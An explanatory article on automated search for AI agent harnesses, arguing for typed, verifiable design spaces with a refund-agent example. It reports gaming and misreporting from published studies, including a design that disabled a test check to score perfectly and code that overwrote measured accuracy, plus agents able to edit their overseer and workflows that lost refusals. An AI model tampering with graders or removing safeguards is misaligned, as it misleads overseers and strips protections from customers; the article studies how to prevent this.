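# Restricting automated search for AI agent designs to spaces that can be verified

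## What automated agent design is and where it can be restricted

In automated agent design, one AI system writes and improves the program through which another does its work. The second system is usually a large language model, which on its own only turns text into text. To look up an order or write to a customer, the model needs a program around it that assembles its instructions, carries out its tool calls, saves what it will need later, and stops when the job is done. Engineers call this program a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. The model and the harness together make up an agent.

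An agent's performance depends heavily on its harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the harness around one fixed model made a sixfold difference on the same benchmark. A developer can therefore improve an agent by retraining the model, which changes its weights (the numbers that training sets), or by changing only the harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes retraining as slower but more stable, and harness changes as faster and easier to undo. Automated agent design changes the harness and keeps the weights fixed.

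An online shop might want an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has four tools: `read_order` fetches the record of a purchase, `search_policy` looks up the shop's return rules, `send_message` writes to the customer and `issue_refund` pays money back. The shop's one firm rule is that a human must approve any refund above 100 dollars. A simple first harness could be a page of instructions plus a loop that passes each customer message to the model and runs whatever tool the model calls. This agent might handle easy cases but refund goods returned months late, because the model often answers before it has looked up the policy. An engineer would read the transcripts, spot the pattern, change the program and try again. In automated search, an AI system does this work.

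The goal of such a search, as Lee and colleagues define it, is the harness with the highest expected score. Written out as a sum, the expected score of a harness $H$ is

$$S(H) = \sum_{x} P(x) \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid H, M, x)\, r(\tau, x)$$

where $M$ is the fixed model, $x$ a task (one customer's request, say), $P(x)$ the share of all tasks that are of this kind, $\tau$ a full record of what the agent might do with the task, $P(\tau \mid H, M, x)$ the probability that it does exactly that, and $r$ the score for that record. Nothing in the formula mentions the 100-dollar rule. Unless $r$ penalises an unapproved refund, or something outside the formula rules it out, a harness that skips the approval step and resolves more cases counts as the better harness.

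### One round of the search

A round starts with a proposal from the designer, the AI system that proposes new designs (papers also call it the "meta agent", "proposer" or "optimizer"). The designer reads the transcripts of failed cases, guesses the cause and writes a new design, which is called a candidate until the search accepts it. For the refund agent, it might write a harness that always calls `search_policy` before the model drafts a reply.

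The search program then runs the candidate, with the same model inside, on a set of practice cases. For customer service, these can be conversations with a simulated customer, as in the benchmark τ-Bench. A grader, meaning the code and data that score a candidate, compares each outcome with the correct one and averages the results.

Next the search has to select a design to build on. Always taking the top scorer risks a dead end, so Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessFlow*, draw the next parent at random from the five best designs so far, with probability

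$$\pi(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{q_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/T}} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{(1+d_i)^{-1}}{\sum_j (1+d_j)^{-1}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the score of design $i$, $d_i$ is the number of designs already descended directly from it, and $T$ controls how much differences in score matter. They use $\varepsilon = 0.35$, so about a third of the weight favours designs the search has explored little.

Last, the search program records what happened, and the designer uses the record to make its next proposal. Lee and colleagues keep the code, scores and transcripts of every candidate in a file system that the designer can search. On a text-classification task, median accuracy was 50.0% with this setup and 34.6% when the designer got code and scores but no transcripts. Limiting what the designer may read is therefore likely to produce worse agents.

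Their typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The best ones are tested on a separate set of tasks only at the end, and the designer never receives those results.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gave the field one of its names and divided any such method into three parts. The search space, or design space, is the set of all designs the method can express. The search algorithm determines how the method explores that space, including what the designer proposes and which designs to build on. The evaluation function scores each candidate and can measure cost, delay or safety as well as accuracy. The shop could put its refund rule into the evaluation function and mark down every unapproved payment. But the score would reflect only violations that occur in the practice cases, and a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh them. If the shop built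 the rule into the search space instead, the method could not express a design that breaks it.

### Meta Agent Search and the case for full code

Hu and colleagues instead made the search space as large as they could. Their method, Meta Agent Search, was one of the first to let the designer write an entire agent in a general programming language. In this approach, called full-code search, the designer may write or rewrite any part of the harness.

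"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" (2024) describes a search in which a language model, the designer, writes new agents in code. The designer gets a Python framework of under 100 lines, with basic functions for querying a model and formatting prompts, and programs a single function that takes in a task and returns an answer. An archive holds the designs so far and can start with known hand-made ones such as chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In each iteration, the designer reads the archive, describes a new idea in words, implements it in code and reviews its work twice for novelty. The candidate then runs on validation tasks, and if the code crashes, the designer gets up to five attempts to repair it. The finished design enters the archive with its score. In the experiments, GPT-4 was the designer and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran inside the agents.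 The search ran for 25 or 30 iterations.

On a set of visual logic puzzles, the best agent used an elaborate feedback mechanism. Its ingredients first appeared separately in iterations 5, 11 and 12, none of which scored highly at the time, and the designer later combined them. A narrower search space might have excluded one of those ingredients.

Hu and colleagues argue for Python mainly because it is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation, so in theory the search can reach any prompt, tool, workflow or combination of them. They add that people can read code, which helps with debugging and safety, that the search can build on existing software, and that language models already program well. Madžar and Mekterović (2026), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, a later survey with the same main title, caution that in practice the search covers only the programs a model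 tends to write, which are far fewer than all possible programs.

The readability argument also has limits. A person can read and judge one Python function, but reviewing sixty candidates, each a whole codebase, is much harder. Code can also be readable to a person without being checkable by a machine. Hu and colleagues themselves relied on manual inspection and on containers, which isolate running code from the rest of the computer.

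By November 2026, Hong and colleagues' full-code search was producing harnesses that averaged 69.5% across six benchmarks. Two widely used hand-built harnesses running the same model, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 64.8% and 61.7%. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the wider field, finds that such systems can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that studies have not yet shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

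### Three widths of design space

Full code is one of three widths now in use, in a division that Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ADIAS*, draw.

In a text-only space, the designer may change instructions, worked examples and other wording, but not the program around them. For the refund agent, it could rewrite the paragraph on late returns but could not add a step to the program.

In a space of predefined components, the designer chooses and arranges parts that people have prepared. The parts may be operators, which are building blocks such as "generate an answer" or "vote among answers", or plain settings. *HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) searches over switches in a coding agent's harness, which control things like compressing long conversations and caching tool results. A designer limited to this space could insert a policy lookup before the refund step if the shop had supplied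 a lookup operator, but it could not invent a new way of calling `issue_refund`.

When the designer can edit an agent's full code, it may rewrite everything, including the lines that ask for human approval. It could remove the approval step as a side effect of another change, for example by dropping one condition while tidying the tool loop.

Madžar and Mekterović use a finer classification with five levels, from a single prompt up to Turing-complete code, and describe a tradeoff between expressiveness and searchability. Higher levels can express more agents, but the search space is larger and evaluation takes more resources.

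Whether the shop's rule is safe depends on which parts of the harness contain it and whether the designer can change them, as well as on the width of the search space. If the rule is only a sentence in the prompt, a text-only search can delete it, and the model may ignore it even if it remains. Changes to wording cannot remove a rule written in program code that runs before `issue_refund`.

Two full-code searches also have limits that are easy to mistake for a narrow space. Jiang and colleagues allow each revision to change at most three components of the harness, but any component can be changed, so a few rounds can still produce any design. Hong and colleagues supply a library of reusable parts, but the designer may adapt them or write its own.

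### When a design space is verifiable

A restriction is worth most if a machine can confirm that it holds. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of all designs that a design language can express, and let $C$ be a set of constraints, each of them a test that a program can carry out on the written design, without running it, and that always finishes with a yes or a no. The verifiable design space is then

$$\mathcal{G}_C = \{\, G \in \mathcal{G} \;:\; c(G) = \text{yes for every } c \in C \,\}$$

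*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent workflow as a graph with nodes (model calls, tool calls, checks), edges that carry control and data between them, settings for each node such as its prompt, a policy for what runs next, and a set of permitted edits. In such a graph, the refund rule becomes the constraint that every path from the start to an `issue_refund` node must pass through a human-approval node, or through a branch that lets only amounts of 100 dollars or less continue. A second constraint must ensure that the amount the person approves, or the branch tests, is the amount `issue_refund` pays. A short program can check both constraints by following the edges. Neither constraint involves the prompts, so the designer can rewrite them all without breaking the guarantee, provided that the software executing the graph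 follows it faithfully.

The same check is much harder in unrestricted Python. The amount may be stored in a variable that any later line can change, and code can build the name of the tool it calls at runtime. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, implies that no program can answer questions like this one correctly for every program in a Turing-complete language. A checker for arbitrary Python must therefore reject some harmless designs, accept some harmful ones, or sometimes fail to finish.

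"Verifiable" always means verifiable with respect to $C$. For example, two refunds of 60 dollars on the same order satisfy the constraints above, so a shop that wants to prevent this has to add a constraint on the total refunded per order.

One of two ways to keep a search inside $\mathcal{G}_C$ is to make every design valid by construction. For example, the shop removes `issue_refund` from the designer's parts list and offers a single operator that checks the amount, asks for approval where needed and only then pays. More generally, if the starting design is in $\mathcal{G}_C$ and every permitted edit preserves validity, then by induction every design the search can reach is valid. The hard part is showing, before the search begins, that each edit preserves validity.

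The other way is to let the designer write anything the language allows, then have a checker reject whatever fails. Wang and Akella (2026), in *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, built a harness that works this way. Agents write policies for their own execution, such as when to compress a long conversation, and a verifier must prove that each policy satisfies stated rules before the harness loads it. The name comes from eBPF, a Linux mechanism that checks small programs before they run in the operating system's core. Checking after generation gives the designer more freedom, but some proposals are wasted. Yue and colleagues warn that a search uses too many resources to be practical if most of its candidates are invalid. Gaps in the checker also matter more with this method, since the designer may propose something invalid that the checker misses. If exploiting a gap raises the score, the search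 will keep doing it.

The two approaches combine well. MermaidFlow, a 2025 system included in Yue and colleagues' survey, writes workflows in a structured diagram language, constrains the steps that evolve them, and checks their validity.

### Where a restriction can go

The design space is only one place to intervene. Following the loop round, a restriction can apply to:

1. the record of earlier rounds, by limiting what the designer may read and preventing it from rewriting any of it;
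2. the language in which the designer writes a design;
3. the operators a design may contain, and the edit operations that may turn one design into another;
4. the static check, which examines the written design before anything runs;
5. the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact;
6. the grader, by keeping it out of reach of both designer and candidate;
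7. the tools, data and network connections that a design can use;
8. the acceptance gate, the rule or review that decides whether a candidate stays in the search or goes into use.

Each of these restricts the search only if some mechanism outside the designer enforces it. Lee and colleagues give their designer a short guide listing which files it can and cannot modify, which works as long as the designer follows it. Jiang and colleagues isolate the evaluator, the task environment and the model from the workspace where the designer edits code. This isolation matters because published searches have already produced harness tampering, which is a change that raises the measured score or breaks an integrity rule without improving the agent.

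## What goes wrong when the search may change anything

A full-code search can go wrong in at least four ways. A candidate may fail to run, do damage by mistake, score higher without being a better agent, or lose a safeguard that somebody wrote into the harness. Each failure needs its own defence. A sandbox, for example, keeps a candidate from deleting the shop's files but doesn't ensure that it still asks for approval before a large refund.

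### Designs that do not run

Some generated designs crash and others never finish. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) extends a method for editing an agent's written instructions to editing its code. It states that any change to control flow risks infinite loops and regressions.

These failures are easy to see and mostly cost money. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let an agent rewrite its own codebase over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in model calls. When an idea was bad, they paid for a long editing session and then for an even more expensive benchmark run.

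Small early tests limit the waste. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent, DGM, that reads the logs of its failures, proposes a feature and edits its own code. Each new version first gets ten coding tasks, and only versions that pass go on to larger sets. The search discards any version that does not compile or can no longer edit code.

Meta Agent Search allows repairs after a crash, and these can also introduce risks. Suppose the refund agent's approval step crashes during practice because no human is there to answer. The crash is harmless, but deleting the step to fix it would let the agent issue refunds without approval.

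### Designs that do damage by mistake

A designer might notice that the payment service is slow and wrap `issue_refund` in a loop that retries after a few seconds. If the first refund went through, the customer gets the money twice.

Hu and colleagues publish their code with a warning about this kind of accident, and so do Zhang and colleagues. Both groups think overtly malicious code is very unlikely with the models they used, but warn that generated code may still act destructively because of "limitations in model capability or alignment". Neither warning describes an actual accident. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes with time limits and found no harmful behaviour in the agents their search produced.

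The evidence on careless code is more direct. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second called for the same tool in a situation where a weakness would matter, such as unpacking an archive that contained a malicious file path. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The researchers picked cases that target known vulnerabilities, and the models are now old, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a current designer writes dangerous code. But it shows that a tool can do its first job well and still be unsafe, so ordinary practice cases may not reveal the problem.

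### Higher scores without better agents

A search keeps designs that score well, so it tends to favor those that exploit any gap between the score and what the shop wants. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that stored past cases in its memory. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then associated refunds with good ratings, and its safety on test requests fell sharply. This agent learned from its stored cases rather than through a design search, but a search that used customer ratings as its score would reward the same habit.

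Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, worked out how much of the gain from a harness search is real. They compared the starting harness $H_0$ and the evolved harness $\hat H$ with two extra versions. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the starting harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses, for example by running it several times and taking a vote. $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the evolved harness with every detected shortcut switched off. The total gain then splits into three parts:

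$$S(\hat H)-S(H_0)=\underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}})-S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computation}}+\underbrace{S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, overfitting on average accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The remaining 32% or so is an upper limit on general improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

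In one case, the designer was improving a small model's harness for simulated household tasks, and it wrote a 503-line program of fixed rules that solved every practice task without ever calling the model. In a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, 21 of the 35 practice questions contained the same answer option, which was correct every time. Three different search methods found this shortcut, including one that could edit only written instructions. Restricting the search to text therefore offers little protection against overfitting.

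Testing on new tasks may not expose a shortcut, because new tasks from the same benchmark often contain it too. One harness for the mathematics benchmark answered all 53 of the new questions that had the telltale option, but only 22 of the other 71. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the task descriptions and the order of fields in tool outputs for 21 software tasks, while keeping the tasks themselves the same. One evolved harness's lead over its starting point fell from 8.57 to 3.81 percentage points.

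Sometimes search does worse than a simpler use of the same budget. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with equal budgets on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Harness search averaged 67.4%, while sampling five attempts with the original harness and letting the model choose among them averaged 72.3%. But the paper found large gains from adapting the harness in long games, so the result depends on the task.

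A candidate can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement, and a designer that writes its own tests can make them easy. Zhang and colleagues report that one design from the DGM search earned a perfect score on a test for a known fault by disabling the check for it, while the fault remained. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the team caught this quickly because the search kept a record of every change.

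### Designs that drop a safeguard

A search that may change anything can edit a model that watches the agent, just as it can edit the refund agent's approval step. Robeyns and colleagues built an agent that started with an overseer, a model that read the agent's activity log every 30 seconds and could cancel its work. The agent could edit the overseer along with everything else.

*ActiveSaddler* (2026) points out that harness updates can change how an agent accesses resources and carries out actions. It recommends treating safety as a separate constraint and never inferring it from better task performance.

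A safeguard can also weaken without anyone deleting a line. Shao and colleagues ran AFlow, which searches for workflows written in code, for 20 rounds on ordinary programming tasks. The starting workflow refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code, and the best evolved one refused 5.6%. The evolved workflow, which looked safe, generated three answers and chose among them. When a request was harmful, the choosing step could favour a detailed, dangerous answer over a harmless imitation. Adding a safety instruction to that step raised refusals to only 13.1%. No rule about approval steps or permitted tools would have flagged this workflow, so the shop also has to test for the behaviour it wants to keep.

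### An audit of harness tampering

Harness tampering covers part of the last two failures. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and Shao searched the published records of five systems for it. They treat all the edits from one iteration as a single harness change. Their opening example is a long, mostly harmless change in which two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it.

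They label each case by the job of the affected code, which they call its functional role, and by the obligation that the change violates. There are five roles:

- Execution code loads, configures and runs a candidate.
- Evaluation code turns the candidate's output into scores or judgments.
- Selection code accepts, rejects or promotes candidates.
- Recording code keeps track of versions, results and decisions.
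- Propagation code passes records, memory or candidates to later iterations.

The seven obligations are conditions that must hold. The table gives an invented breach of each from the refund search.

| Obligation | What must hold | A breach in the refund search |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion about its target | The score counts closed conversations as correct refunds |
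| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for | The log shows an approval that nobody gave |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its set procedure | The harness reruns failed cases and counts only the best attempt |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions and resources stay within permitted limits | The candidate reads the answers to the practice cases |
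| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its identity and contents | The candidate rewrites the returns policy |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item points to the candidate, run and version it came from | A new candidate inherits its parent's score |
| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present when it matters | Hard cases drop out of the average |

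The overwritten accuracy is a recording case that violates representational fidelity. The labels depend only on what the change altered, regardless of intent or whether it helped the candidate. A bug that loses a log entry can therefore count as tampering, so the audit's figures are not rates of deliberate cheating.

Real harness changes come without verified labels, so Wang and colleagues tested the auditors on planted edits. They took recorded changes from three of the systems (HyperAgents, DGM and AFlow) and had GPT 5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. In each pair, one edit violated a stated obligation, while the other sat in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose but violated nothing. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor could not succeed just by recognising the model's style. People checked the quality of a subset.

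Most of the auditors were language models with instructions. In one task, with 1,765 samples, an auditor judged a marked piece of code. Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time and GPT 5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, 89.6%. The other task, with 1,801 samples, was harder because the auditor had to find the bad lines itself. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the planted violations and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless twins. Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, at about 3% of Sol's cost. The weakest model found only 24.8%. Luna named the correct role for only 40.2% of the planted violations and the correct obligation for 46.0%, counting missed violations as errors.

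Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit the real records, one iteration at a time. ADAS is their name for Meta Agent Search. HyperAgents, the system from *Hyperagents* (2026), resembles DGM but can also rewrite the part of itself that generates changes. ScientistOne is an automated research system whose agents edit their task workspace but do not evolve a harness.

| System | What it may change | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent (average) |
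|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | One Python function | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not known |
| HyperAgents | Its own code, including the part that proposes changes | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | Its own code | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Its task workspace | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | A workflow in code, with ready-made operators | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

For the last column, the researchers traced the ancestors of each run's best agent and counted the findings that were still active. The ADAS records lack the information to do this. In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations, so selection by score evidently did not remove them. Several of AFlow's final agents had no findings.

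The type of finding also varied. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation code. In DGM, recording stood out at 30%, and in ADAS, execution was the most common role at 42%. These shares are less reliable than the overall rates because Luna often gets the role wrong.

### Why AFlow's low rate is hard to interpret

The amount of code a designer can change does not explain the differences in the table well. AFlow's designer could change the least, and AFlow had the fewest findings, which makes sense because a designer cannot rewrite scoring code that it cannot reach. But the ADAS designer writes a single function, far less than the whole codebase that DGM may edit, and ADAS has the highest rate of all. The ADAS space may still be wide in another sense, because the function is in unrestricted Python. The audit cannot separate the effect of how much code a designer may change from the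 effect of how freely it may write that code.

The systems differ in many other ways. ADAS dates from 2024 and used GPT-4 to design agents for puzzles, mathematics and reading. DGM used a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to work on software repositories for 80 iterations. AFlow's runs lasted 20 iterations at most, so findings had less time to accumulate in its best agents.

The size of each change also matters, because the auditor makes mistakes. If every harmless edit had an independent 6.3% chance of setting off a false alarm, a clean iteration with two edits would be flagged about 12% of the time, and one with ten edits about 48% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, since the harmless twins in the test were designed to resemble tampering and ordinary edits mostly do not. Still, a system that makes large changes will look worse than an equally clean one that makes small changes.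 Luna also misses some real cases, which lowers the number of findings. The planted edits came only from HyperAgents, DGM and AFlow, so the test did not measure Luna's accuracy on ADAS or ScientistOne, although the researchers inspected a sample of its findings on real changes by hand.

AFlow's 18.3% is therefore suggestive at best. A controlled test would keep the designer, model, tasks and budget the same and vary only the design space. A low tampering rate also doesn't make a search safe, because the best workflow AFlow found rarely refused harmful requests.

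### Matching restrictions to failures

For the refund agent, the four failures call for the following restrictions.

| Failure | Example in the refund search | Restriction meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The design does not run | A loop calls `search_policy` forever | A workflow language that rules out malformed designs, a static check before the run, and a time limit |
| The design does damage by mistake | A retry pays the same refund twice | A sandbox with a fake payment service during the search, and a payment tool that refuses duplicates in real use |
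| The score rises but the agent is no better | The agent learns a phrase that only simulated customers with valid claims use | A grader and logs that neither designer nor candidate can alter, and fresh test cases with different wording and format |
| The design drops a safeguard | A tidied tool loop no longer asks for approval above 100 dollars | A payment operator with the approval step built in, edit operations that cannot remove it, and an acceptance gate that tests for it separately from the score |

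## Writing agent designs in a typed workflow language

In programming, a type is a label for a kind of value, such as a number, a date or a customer's order. A typed step declares its input and output types. For example, the tool `read_order` might take a `Request` and return an `Order`. If the next step takes an `Order`, a program can confirm that the two steps fit together by comparing the labels, without running either step.

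Connections can also have labels. If a step compares the amount a customer paid with the amount they want back, a label on each incoming connection shows which amount is which. Once every step has a type and every connection has a label, a checker can go through the workflow one connection at a time.

The type checker can catch more errors when the types are more specific. *$\lambda_A$* (Liu, 2026) defines a formal language for agents in which every model call has the same type, text to text, because a language model only turns text into text. If every step has this type, any step can connect to any other, so comparing types finds no errors. The language therefore also has refinement types, written $\{x : \tau \mid P(x)\}$, which contain only the values of type $\tau$ that pass a test $P$. One such type could be "text that states an amount of at most 100 dollars".

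### MermaidFlow's typed graphs

*MermaidFlow* (2025) uses typed graphs for automated agent design. In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, the designer writes Python, which mixes the plan of a workflow with the details of its code. MermaidFlow's designer writes only the plan, in Mermaid, a text notation for flowcharts. A line such as `PROBLEM --> |input| SOLVER` draws a labelled arrow between two steps.

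Each step has a name, a type and some attributes, such as its role or prompt. The language has six kinds of step:

- Interface steps mark where the problem enters and where the answer leaves.
- Custom steps call a model with a given role and prompt.
- Programmer steps have a model write code for a maths problem and run it.
- CustomCodeGenerate steps write code as the answer to a programming problem.
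- Test steps run that code against test cases.
- ScEnsemble steps combine several solutions into one.

The design space contains the workflows in this notation that satisfy a constraint set, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{static}}$. The constraints require matching types along each arrow, suitable roles, and a connected graph. The space also excludes workflows with cycles.

The designer explores this space using six edit operations. In the table, $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are a step's input and output types.

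| Edit operation | What it does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Node substitution | Changes a step's attributes, such as its prompt | None, since the type stays the same |
| Node addition | Puts a new step $n$ on the arrow from $a$ to $b$ | $T_{\text{out}}(a)=T_{\text{in}}(n)$ and $T_{\text{out}}(n)=T_{\text{in}}(b)$ |
| Edge rewiring | Replaces the arrow from $a$ to $b$ with one from $a$ to $c$, or from $c$ to $b$ | $T_{\text{out}}(a)=T_{\text{in}}(c)$, or $T_{\text{out}}(c)=T_{\text{in}}(b)$ |
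| Node deletion | Removes $b$ from the path $a \to b \to c$ and joins $a$ to $c$ | $T_{\text{out}}(a)=T_{\text{in}}(c)$ |
| Subgraph mutation | Replaces one part of the graph with another | Both parts take in the same types and give out the same types |
| Crossover | Swaps parts of two graphs at a step they share | Both new graphs still satisfy the constraints |

### Editing the refund agent as a typed graph

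MermaidFlow's built-in step types are for maths and programming, so the shop would have to define its own. The graph below shows only the path where the shop pays.

```
START --> |request| read_order
read_order --> |case| decide
decide --> |proposal| authorize
authorize --> |approved| issue_refund
issue_refund --> |receipt| FINISH
```

| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | `Request` | `Case` (the request and the order record) |
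| `decide`, a model call | `Case` | `Proposal` (an amount and a reason) |
| `authorize` | `Proposal` | `Approved` |
| `issue_refund` | `Approved` | `Receipt` |

The `authorize` step passes amounts of 100 dollars or less, asks a person about anything larger, and stops the run if the person refuses.

Suppose the designer notices that the agent refunds goods returned months late. It proposes to insert `search_policy`, which takes in a `Case`, adds the return rules and gives out a `Case`, between `read_order` and `decide`. Both conditions for node addition hold:

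$$T_{\text{out}}(\texttt{read\_order}) = \texttt{Case} = T_{\text{in}}(\texttt{search\_policy})$$

$$T_{\text{out}}(\texttt{search\_policy}) = \texttt{Case} = T_{\text{in}}(\texttt{decide})$$

Next the designer notices that some refunds wrongly include the shipping fee. It proposes a model step called `recalculate`, which takes in a `Proposal` and gives out a corrected `Proposal`, and puts it between `authorize` and `issue_refund`. Now the first condition fails:

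$$T_{\text{out}}(\texttt{authorize}) = \texttt{Approved} \;\neq\; \texttt{Proposal} = T_{\text{in}}(\texttt{recalculate})$$

The second condition fails too, because `issue_refund` does not accept a `Proposal`. The edit would have let a model change the amount after a person had approved it. The same step fits between `decide` and `authorize`, where changing the amount does no harm.

Deleting `authorize` fails for a similar reason, because `decide` returns a `Proposal` and `issue_refund` takes an `Approved`. If the shop had used one type, `Refund`, for both proposed and approved refunds, the deletion and the late recalculation would both have passed. The protection requires that approved refunds have their own type, that only `authorize` returns it, and that the designer cannot define new steps that do.

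### Whether valid designs stay valid

*MermaidFlow* states as a lemma that each edit operation keeps a valid graph valid, so a search that starts from a valid design would produce only valid designs.

The type conditions alone do not prove the lemma. Suppose the refund graph has two consecutive steps that each take and return a `Case`: `search_policy`, then `check_history`, which adds the customer's past refunds. Edge rewiring allows the designer to redirect the arrow between `check_history` and `decide` so that it goes from `check_history` back to `search_policy`, because the types match. The new graph has a cycle, and `decide` no longer gets any input. The lemma holds only if a valid edit must also respect the constraints on connections and cycles, and the edited graph must then be checked against them.

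The designer is a language model. It reads instructions that describe the edit operations, along with one or two earlier designs, their scores and logs of their failures, and then writes a whole new graph. Because it writes the graph itself rather than applying the operations as a program would, it can get the notation wrong or make an edit that the rules forbid.

MermaidFlow therefore runs a checker on the output. Mermaid's own compiler tests the syntax, and a second program tests five rules:

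1. The graph has a start and an end.
2. Every step lies on a path from the start and has a path to the end.
3. The start and the end are Interface steps.
4. Every step has a type from the permitted list.
5. Every ScEnsemble step has at least two inputs.

If a graph fails, the designer gets the error messages and tries again.

These rules cover less than $\mathcal{C}_{\text{static}}$. None compares the types at the two ends of an arrow, and Mermaid's compiler will draw an arrow between any two boxes. None checks for cycles either, so a graph with an extra arrow from `check_history` back to `search_policy` would pass. The instructions for a model that picks the most promising of four candidates mention wrong connections and circular dependencies, but this relies on the model's judgment rather than a static check.

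The best workflow for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, breaks one of the unchecked rules, though this did no harm. The designer's instructions require a Programmer step to get its problem from the start of the graph. In this workflow, the last Programmer step gets its only input from the ScEnsemble step, and the Python code passes it the chosen answer as the problem.

The published algorithm has another gap, which is easier to close. If every attempt fails the checks, the algorithm still returns the latest graph when it reaches its attempt limit, and the search turns that graph into code. A team that relies on its checker should discard the graph instead.

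### How often the designs run

Even with these gaps, the restricted language helped the designer produce programs that run. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, MermaidFlow produced valid Python over 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for AFlow, whose designer edits Python directly. *MermaidFlow* doesn't report how many attempts these rates are based on. Some of the difference may come from sending faulty graphs back for repair, a step that a search in Python could also include.

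Current models write far better Python, so the difference is probably smaller now, but they still make mechanical mistakes. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites GitHub's rewrite of a large program in Rust with the help of AI agents. The compiler found 8,678 errors, and 84% were mechanical faults in names, types and traits, which are Rust's declarations of what a type can do. A type checker finds such faults before anything runs. In April 2026, *Chat2Workflow* still described generating executable workflows directly as challenging for language models.

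The choice of notation also matters. *FlowMind* (2026) describes code as expressive but strict about syntax, and fixed templates as more reliably valid but less flexible, with structured data formats in between. *FLOW-BENCH* (2025) argues that models should write business workflows in Python because they have seen so much of it. Workflows in BPMN, the usual notation for business processes, were on average 25 times as long as in Python, and one simple flow took 3,151 characters in BPMN and 148 in Python. A team could combine the two ideas by letting the designer write in a small subset of Python that an ordinary parser converts into a typed graph.

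### From the checked graph to the running code

MermaidFlow's search runs and scores a Python program that GPT-4o mini writes from a graph that has passed the checker. The program can differ from the graph, as it does in the paper's example for HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, although *MermaidFlow* presents the translation as straightforward and reliable. In the graph, a solution that fails its test goes to a CustomCodeGenerate step, whose output goes straight to the end. The Python program calls a Custom step instead, tests the new solution, and returns the old one if the new one also fails. It also passes the original problem to steps that have no arrow from the problem in the graph.

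These changes are sensible and may even improve the agent. But the search attributes to the graph a score that came from the Python code, so it can keep a design because of something that isn't in it. In the refund agent, an equally sensible change might be to retry a payment that timed out, or to continue when the approver does not answer, and the graph would still pass every check.

The simplest remedy is to replace the model with a fixed, ordinary program that does the translation. If each kind of step corresponds to one function with known arguments, the program can follow the arrows and call the functions in order. Tan and colleagues need no separate translation into another language, because their interpreter executes the same representation that their compiler checks.

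If a design has to run on another framework, the translator should reuse existing code wherever it can. *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (Banu, 2026) describes translators from one agent framework to five others. An early version for LangGraph, a popular framework, reimplemented the logic of each component and needed ten rounds of code review before it behaved like the original. Banu then made each LangGraph step call the same function that the original framework uses. All five translations preserved the three kinds of guarantee that Banu tested, although two changed the shape of the graph. The tests confirmed that each guarantee's statement, parameters and evidence survived and could be verified again, but they did not cover the behavior of the model inside.

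Sometimes a model has to do the translation, for example when the source is a procedure in plain English. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) adds a validator for this case. It checks whether the new workflow keeps the intended behaviour of the old one, because a workflow can have correct syntax and still behave differently. *Compiled AI* (2026) checks the generated code for security, syntax, execution and accuracy before deployment.

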